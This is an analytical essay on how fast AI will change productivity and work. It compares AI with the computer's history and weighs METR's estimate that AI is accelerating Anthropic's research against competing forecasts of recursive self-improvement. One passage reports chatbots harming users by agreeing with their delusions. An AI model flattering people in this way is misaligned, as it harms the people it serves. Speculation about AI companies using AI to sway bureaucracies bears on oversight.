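Two studies dominated early discussion of AI's effect on work. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 per cent on average, with large gains for novices and little gain for the most experienced. In the other, a randomised trial run by the research group METR in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them 20 per cent faster.

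The programming result did not hold in a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the original study now seemed to finish tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Its researchers considered the estimate unreliable and thought it probably understated the speedup, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

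The best evidence for the whole workforce is still workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them. Bick and colleagues ask users how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI. In August 2026 the answers implied savings of 2.1 per cent of all work hours. Workers spent 5.3 per cent of their hours using AI, so the same work would have taken 7.4 per cent without it, which means AI cut the time for those tasks by more than a quarter. These estimates may be wrong, since the programmers METR studied misjudged even whether AI saved them time.

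Time savings elsewhere are similar. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in 2024, which found that chatbots saved their users about 2.8 per cent of their working time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that Korean users saved 3.8 per cent, but they worked less intensely and took the gain as leisure on the job instead of producing more. Savings of this kind benefit workers but do not raise measured productivity.

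Bick and colleagues estimated from their 2024 data that saving 1.4 per cent of working hours could raise productivity by 1.1 per cent. At the same ratio, saving 2.1 per cent could raise it by about 1.65 per cent, or a little over 0.4 points for each year since ChatGPT came out. By Crafts's figures, computing contributed nearly 0.7 points a year between 1974 and 1990, when Solow could not find its effect in the statistics, and 1.79 points a year at its peak. If AI's contribution is still smaller than computing's was in Solow's day, it is not surprising that economists have trouble seeing it. The comparison is rough, because computing's figures include investment in the machines and the estimate for AI does not. Such investment is already large. According to Lichtenberg, American spending on AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP.

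*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even smaller effects. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, again a little under half a point a year. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes how firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors on earnings calls, even though no clear effect appears in the aggregate data.

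Gallup's figures suggest why individual gains have not added up to larger ones. In May 2026, 65 per cent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their own productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in how they collaborate. Factory owners of the 1890s who attached an electric motor to their old shafts would have given similar answers, but so would people using a tool that was never going to transform anything. The surveys therefore cannot show which case applies to AI.

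### Whether checking will hold AI back

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that AI will raise productivity growth as much as computers did. He argues that computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and that people could trust the results: "A spreadsheet could propagate bad inputs, but it did not invent arithmetic." AI produces the finished memo or program, and it can make mistakes that look plausible. Whoever is responsible for the result therefore has to check it, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax," and checking takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

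Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a memo and AI can draft it in five minutes. If she can check the draft in 25 minutes, she saves half an hour. If she has to redo the research to check it, that takes the full hour and she loses five minutes. Frey interprets the two early experiments the same way. AI helped with customer support because the answers are standardised and easy to judge, while METR's programmers spent their time reviewing and correcting its output.

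AI usage data support part of this. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of research by Bick and colleagues, compares actual use with "exposure" scores, which are researchers' ratings of how much of a job AI could affect. The rate of AI use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants is 16.8 per cent, against a predicted 61 per cent. Use is also below prediction for prescribing treatments and for examining documents for accuracy and compliance. In all three cases, mistakes have serious consequences and privacy rules are strict, but the data do not show which matters more.

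But people use AI more than predicted for researching laws and legal precedents, where mistakes also have serious consequences. A likely reason is that citations are easy to check, since anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists. Frey's example supports this explanation more than he acknowledges. When the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing citations that AI had invented, the opposing lawyers caught them, as the firm itself could have done. The difficulty of checking is what holds AI back in such work, and checking can be easy even when an error would have serious consequences.

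AI's work is easiest to check when a machine can do the checking. Programmers run automated tests on new code, and Gallup finds the highest productivity among employees who use AI for coding and automation. In mathematics, software called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, however long, and a person only has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one they wanted. Tests are a weaker guarantee, because code can pass them and still be badly organised or solve the wrong problem. Checking therefore takes people almost no effort for a formal proof but a great deal for a business strategy, whose errors may take years to show.

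The contrast with AI is also weaker for early computers than for the spreadsheet. ENIAC's tubes kept failing, and CBS distrusted the UNIVAC's election forecast, which was correct. Users came to trust computers after decades of improvements in components and in ways of catching errors. Frey wants similar improvements for AI, including audit trails and clear standards of care, and expects them to arrive more slowly than new models. His argument therefore supports a delayed effect better than a permanently smaller one.

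His reading of the national statistics is consistent with either. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. After economists at the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of people and machines working harder, growth over the year was 0.2 per cent. This is evidence against a boom in 2025, but computing's best years began a quarter of a century after the microprocessor.

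### Coyle on what people will want

Frey is concerned with how well AI can supply things, while the economist Diane Coyle asks who will want them. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that economic growth comes from meeting human needs, and that solved problems stop driving growth. Printing changed Europe enormously, and a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have seen a press and concluded that printing would become the main source of growth. Yet printing now makes up 0.5 per cent of Britain's GDP, and electricity generation about 2 per cent.

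The reason is that light became much cheaper. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the labour needed to buy an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. People bought far more light but still spent less on it. Coyle expects that if AI makes much of today's office work equally cheap, that work's share of the economy will also shrink, while whatever remains scarce will become more valuable. She guesses that human relationships and trust will be what remains scarce.

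Coyle contrasts this with three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, which start from AI's effects on jobs.

| Anthropic scenario | Yearly GDP growth | Years for GDP to double |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 29 |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 13 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 5 |

For comparison, she estimates that broadband internet added about one point to American growth in the late 1990s, bringing it to around 5 per cent. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among people who do cognitive work. Coyle likens the scenario's growth to China's over the past quarter-century, but this understates how extreme the scenario is. Even in its fastest decades, China's growth averaged nearer 10 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in about seven years.

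Coyle's argument is a good reason to distrust any forecast that multiplies the number of tasks AI can do by the time it saves on each. People will not want ten times as many legal memos just because they can have them. But her argument does not show that growth will be slow, because a technology can end up as a small share of the economy and still produce a boom along the way. Electricity's share is small today, but in the 1920s it added nearly a full percentage point a year to American growth while factories were reorganising around it. Coyle also accepts that AI may greatly speed up discovery in fields such as health and energy, and the demand for longer, healthier lives is far from satisfied. She identifies what the growth scenarios leave out, but her argument gives no way to estimate how much lower their figures should be.

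### Unplanned uses, and layoffs that have not come

If growth depends on new wants, unplanned uses of AI matter. The exposure scores are useful here because they cover every occupation, not just those that later made news, so testing them involves little selection by hindsight. The better scores explain roughly half of the variation in use across occupations and tasks, which is respectable for a forecast. But use is about double the predicted rate among computer and office machine repairers (75.7 per cent), special education teachers (70.9) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0). The survey covered nearly 14,000 workers in all, so the samples for the rarer occupations are small and their figures imprecise.

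These workers seem to use AI for ordinary tasks. Equitable Growth explains that their jobs also involve finding information, planning and communicating, which AI does for office workers too. The forecasters mostly knew what AI could do but misjudged who would find it useful. Gibson's point that an object's affordances depend on the user applies closely here. A chatbot that can explain a manual is more useful to someone repairing a printer than the job's official task list would suggest.

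The extent of use outside work was a bigger surprise. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), automatically classified more than a million conversations and found that by mid-2025 about 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Most people wanted practical advice, information or help with writing, and only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that such studies put too many conversations into generic categories that could belong to almost any job.

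Companionship, the most discussed of the unexpected uses, made up a small share of ChatGPT messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent, and games and role play for 0.4 per cent. But people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, so 1.9 per cent came to nearly 50 million, and the count leaves out apps designed as companions. Such use also casts some doubt on Coyle's guess that value will move to human relationships, since some people evidently accept a machine as a companion.

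This use was also partly foreseeable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that people had anticipated addiction and other mental-health problems from chatbots by analogy with social media. They did not anticipate that chatbots would cause harm by agreeing with users' delusions. The analogy suggested the right kind of harm, but not how it would happen or how to prevent it.

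Other predicted effects, including large-scale election manipulation and mass layoffs, have been smaller than expected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists think the layoffs are only delayed, while sceptics reply that managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers have recently laid off or dismissed well over a million people in an ordinary month.

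The count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI misses jobs that companies stop filling. Using a model meant to include those jobs, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026. The count also includes layoffs for which AI was only an excuse. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, and AI's ability to replace people is very unlikely to have fallen thirtyfold in five months. When the Census Bureau asked businesses directly in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent said that AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 2.3 per cent that it had increased it and 2.0 per cent that it had reduced it. The clearest effect on employment so far is in construction, where Goldman estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the industry's normal trend.

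## Whether AI differs from the computer in ways that break the comparison

Four years of figures on AI's spread fit a repeat of the computer's pace, but they also fit the early stage of a faster spread. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster has to know what slowed the computer and whether the same things will slow AI. Two essays from 2025 disagree about this because they start from different theories of how a new capability comes to affect society.

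### A speed limit at each stage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will affect society in the way other powerful technologies have. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word isn't a slight. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, and Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Developers turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. Early adopters learn what they can do with them, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to software that fits each person's needs.

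Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. A model may be able to do a task but still be too unreliable to sell. Users take time to change their habits and, as one of the pair told O'Reilly, companies outside the AI industry have to work out new business models. The pace of institutional change is the hardest to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

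Suppose the four stages take three, three, four and twenty years, or thirty in all. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls by only 2.7 years. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept very rapid progress in AI research and still expect its effects to come slowly. In practice the stages overlap, and a better invention may shorten the later ones. But on their account, most of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them.

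This makes their thesis hard to test with news about AI models. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, many turned to the essay, but its authors said they had misunderstood it. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against the thesis. Only data on the later stages can test it.

They also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments and companies have many chances to shape them. The prescription may be good, but a reason to want hospitals to adopt AI carefully is not evidence that they will.

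Narayanan and Kapoor use an analogy to explain why they limit how far ahead they look. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". Babbage is a partial counterexample, since he designed a computer while the Industrial Revolution was still under way, though his design didn't show what computers would do to society. The analogy also measures distance in years, but how far ahead people can predict depends on the number of inventions in between. If AI shortens the time between inventions, people may be able to predict only ten years ahead instead of a hundred.

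*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier technologies. The logic is right, because AI's effects might arrive gradually for a while, as electricity's did, before the two technologies diverge. The case for continuity therefore needs reasons to think that the limits slowing AI's effects will last.

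### The case for a break

The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years of 2025 AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting systems will make estimates based on present AI useless. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that automation of AI research would increase gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures group agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that continuous change can still be fast enough to be dangerous. The two sides disagree about how fast the change will be.

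The project's argument about diffusion depends on three kinds of adopter: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, and they have no old procedures that keep them from using their newest models. If the loop runs inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't slow it. The companies could then use much more capable AI to remove barriers elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

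Its other main argument is that AI fits into existing work unusually easily because it resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. If so, AI requires less reorganisation than electricity did, because offices have long known how to give work to assistants. Factories in 1890 had no comparable place ready for an electric motor. But the resemblance also limits the early gains, since an office that uses AI only as an extra assistant has changed no more than a factory that installed an electric motor and kept its old shafts.

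Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object to visions of AI dissolving human institutions like the universal solvent alchemists imagined. Their objection applies to the claim about red tape. A bureaucracy often moves slowly because people with conflicting interests each have a say, and a cleverer argument from one side may not change what the others want.

Garfinkel's historical survey gives reason to expect gradual effects, but he also explains what would make AI an exception. He distinguishes general-purpose technologies from a smaller group he calls revolutionary, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine, which changed the basic nature of production. AI might join that group if it replaced human labour in most work.

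A standard formula for output shows why this would matter so much. In it, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings and *L* is labour. Doubling *K* alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because there are no extra workers to use the extra machines. If machines can also do the work that *L* stands for, doubling the machines doubles output. The shortage of people, which limited what every earlier machine could add, would then no longer hold back growth. Computers replaced clerks who did arithmetic but left most work to people, so they never removed that limit.

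We can use this distinction to identify what would end the comparison, but not to predict when that would happen. If an AI could do half of all work, a company would still have to wait for people to do the other half, and the AI's economic effects might look ordinary for a time.

### The steps by which computers gained their uses

The dispute is easier to judge by taking the steps that made computers useful one at a time. Engineers improved the machines, people in other fields supplied complementary inventions, users discovered what computers were good for, and organisations adapted to them.

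| Step | Who did it for the computer | What AI can now do | What would still slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Engineers, with some help from earlier computers | Write research code and run experiments | Computing power for experiments, ideas that get harder to find |
| Complementary invention | Scientists and engineers in many fields | Write software, prove theorems, suggest designs | Construction, trials, experiments on people |
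| Discovery of uses | Users, often far from the makers | Suggest uses, or attempt whatever a user describes | Finding out what people want |
| Reorganisation | Managers, workers, lawmakers | Draft procedures, convert old software, take over whole tasks | Law, liability, conflicting interests |

Unlike the early computer, AI can do part of the work at every step. How much that matters depends on the last column, because a process with several necessary steps cannot go faster than its slowest step.

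### Improvement, and METR's look inside Anthropic

Computers, too, have helped to improve themselves. By the 1970s engineers were using them to lay out chips too complicated to draw by hand. This may have helped to sustain the pace of improvement, but it did not raise it. In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast from a doubling of components every year to one about every two years.

AI may now be speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond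 free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for this difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

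According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, which agrees with earlier data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a change in method that people had introduced. A faster trend alone therefore does not show that AI is doing the research.

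Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who accepts the conclusion, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He also concedes that someone who looks only at publicly released models could see a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. The acceleration becomes clear only when the models that Anthropic had not released are included.

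METR had better access than any previous outside evaluator, and its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own statement would. A doubling is the best single guess, though a much smaller change is still possible. The estimate also covers only one company and well-specified tasks. It still counts against a remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which said in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. It does not affect the guide's main thesis, because that thesis does not depend on research being slow.

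### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) derives this in three stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units while computing power grows as before would require the contribution from better methods to triple to three units. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

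Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so two to three times as much progress in methods needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak evidence, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

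Kwa (2026), also of METR but giving a personal opinion, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Coding is only part of research. If code and the other inputs matter equally, and the others stay the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. Kwa assumes in all of them that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

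Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour alone gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. Once Tadepalli counts the added computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

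The difference is partly a matter of accounting, because AI was the company's reason for buying the extra computing power. It still matters to a forecaster, because software can be copied in seconds, but making chips and building the power supply are subject to the usual limits on how fast industries can expand.

### Whether the loop can run on software alone

The AI Futures forecast depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner, not just on a single doubling of the pace. Suppose the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes researchers twelve months, each doubling makes research twice as fast, and each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the third takes 6.75 months. Ten doublings take under four years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

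If everything else stays the same but research also depends on a fixed supply of computing power, as in Cotra's model, so that a doubling makes research only √2, or 1.41, times as fast, then the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 12.7 months and the third takes 13.5. Progress slows down. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how far clever researchers can manage without experiments, and nobody has measured either well.

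Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop can go far on a fixed pool of computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 per cent and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

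Erdil's forecast is slower than Kokotajlo's but still fast compared with the history of the computer. Erdil expects machines to be able to do all human work within eighteen years of ChatGPT's release, whereas computers still could not do so seventy years after the UNIVAC. The two disagree about one mechanism and its timing, but both expect the comparison with the computer to fail eventually. Neither forecast comes from a formula, and Erdil says only that the evidence does not yet justify high confidence in the loop.

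People also dispute whether AI can learn to do research the way it learned mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has checkable measures too, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing a measure that nobody can game. Patel replied that real advances show up on many measures at once. His example was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which its inventors built for translation but which turned out to work for much else.

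History supports that reply, but the transformer's inventors did not know in advance that translation scores would lead them to something general. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet most of the field has kept to the transformer. They also cite a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk. Because METR's index measures results instead of papers, it can show that progress has not stalled so far, but it can't show whether current methods will stop producing progress.

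### AI as a method of invention

Better AI would matter most if it also sped up other people's inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three kinds of technology. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The dynamo kept prompting new inventions in the industries that used it. The microscope made research itself more productive. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have taken a long time to absorb technologies this important.

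The difference between the first kind and the last becomes large over long periods. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year. A light bulb that adds 10 per cent to its level leaves it permanently 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. A microscope that raises growth to 2 per cent leaves productivity 28 per cent higher after fifty years, and the gap keeps widening. Crafts's view of the Industrial Revolution rests on the same distinction.

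AI is already a method of invention in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is for any computer. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own work as checking, simplifying and explaining.

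These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. They are less direct evidence about technology, because mathematics needs no laboratory, materials or permission, and it has an exact test of success. A proof that a faster method exists also may not give engineers a faster program, because the saving can be too small to notice on problems of practical size. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) treats the surge in mathematics as a guide to what will happen once AI automates its own research. Two months later, Patel pointed out that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, "can't be my video editor".

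The live map required more than mathematics. An AI in 1960 could perhaps have worked out the equations for satellite navigation in an afternoon, but people would still have had to build the rockets, launch the satellites and survey the streets. Each of these took years, mostly for reasons other than a shortage of ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about experiments. Learning how a drug or an economic policy works requires testing it on people, and societies rightly limit the speed of such tests. Their main example is the self-driving car, which took over two decades to develop because each round of road testing had to be safe. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

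The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars have taken so long to develop because current AI needs so much data, and that future AI may need less. It adds that a better learner might find out much about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT already has each day.

This reply works for learning to drive, but not for proving that a car drives safely. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, a company that wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better than one per 100 million must drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A car that learned to drive perfectly in ten minutes would need the same distance, unless regulators accepted other evidence. Drug trials have a similar limit, because nobody can observe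 five-year survival in less than five years. AI can choose better candidate drugs and so waste fewer trials. That may be a large gain, but it shortens the search for a drug far more than the trials themselves.

Software is the main exception. An AI can write a program, test it and put it into use without waiting for manufacturing or clinical trials. Forecasts based on the computer's history are therefore likely to be too slow where the missing complement is more software, but they look more reliable where it is a power line, a satellite or a medicine.

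### Uses and organisations

Finding a use for the computer required knowledge of both the machine and the user's business, as Rosenberg's airline examples showed, and then someone had to write a program. With AI, the person who knows the problem can test a use directly. A printer mechanic, for example, can describe a fault in ordinary words and get help without waiting for a company to decide to make a product for printer mechanics.

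AI can also propose uses and build trial products far more cheaply than a team of engineers. But designers learn what people want mainly by giving them a product and watching them use it, and however many products AI builds, people have only so much time to try them. Narayanan makes a related point that developers cannot tell from a model's test scores whether anyone will find the product useful. Discovery can still speed up considerably, especially for small uses that one person can try alone. Uses that work only when many people adopt them together, as the telephone did, will continue to spread only as fast as people change their habits.

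Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is about reorganisation. AI can draft new procedures in a day and rewrite a company's old software, but it can't make itself legally responsible for a patient or settle which department loses its budget. New companies can avoid some of these problems by building around AI from the start, but they may take decades to displace older companies that are still worth running, as electric factories did.

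Some of the disagreement is about persuasion. If AI became far better than any person at changing minds, institutional resistance would do less to slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events, particularly when those people have simple automated tools. The AI Futures Project replies that evolution never selected people for such skills, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects that premise, arguing that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that people will have AI among their tools. The predictions about persuasion and forecasting can both be tested, unlike most claims in this dispute.

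Few of these obstacles exist inside an AI company, so the comparison with the computer is weakest for AI research, where METR found the acceleration, and strongest for hospitals, courts and power grids.

### Tooze and the comfort of precedent

The historian Adam Tooze doubts that such comparisons are worth making. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, observes that people who turn to history in an uncertain time usually tell a story that ended tolerably, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. He thinks the ending is more consoling when it goes unmentioned, and he asks whether anyone would cite these cases so lightly if they had ended in a nightmare. In his view, such comparisons lead people to miss how new their situation is.

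Tooze does not discuss the computer, but the charge applies well to it. Most people who hear the comparison know that computers caused a lot of confusion, eliminated some jobs and, on the whole, made the world richer. Saying that AI is like the computer therefore suggests that AI will turn out well, without giving an argument for it. People who make the comparison also seldom mention those who lived through the slow decades, including the clerks whose work disappeared, and this omission helps their case.

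Frightening analogies can mislead in the same way. The AI Futures Project compares the gap between advanced AI and people to the one between Mozart and a tree shrew, and Patel's guests discussed whether superintelligence would be more like our descendants or like invaders. Anyone who compares it to invaders has already assumed how the story ends. Tooze's complaint about false comfort doesn't help us identify sound analogies, because how an analogy makes us feel doesn't determine whether it is accurate or relevant. We still have to check whether the cause of the earlier outcome is present in the new case.

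Tooze applies that test himself when he argues that the AI race is not a repeat of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A government ran that programme, and stopping it would not have crashed the stock market. Private fortunes and borrowed money pay for AI, so far more people stand to lose if it stops. This is a strict disanalogy and a useful one, but he found it by comparing the two cases closely. This kind of financing also has precedents in the British railway boom of the 1840s and the internet boom of the 1990s. Even when he describes the present as something new, he does so with a mixture of old films, including *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Big Short*.

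Every technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so calling AI unprecedented predicts something only if it means that the delays and growth rates of earlier technologies will be poor guides to AI. That claim is a forecast, and anyone who makes it should be able to name the cause of delay that has disappeared and give evidence that it has. The doubling METR measured is such evidence for AI research. There is no comparable evidence yet for the rest of the economy, and people have announced a break with the past before, as the promoters of nuclear power did in the 1950s.
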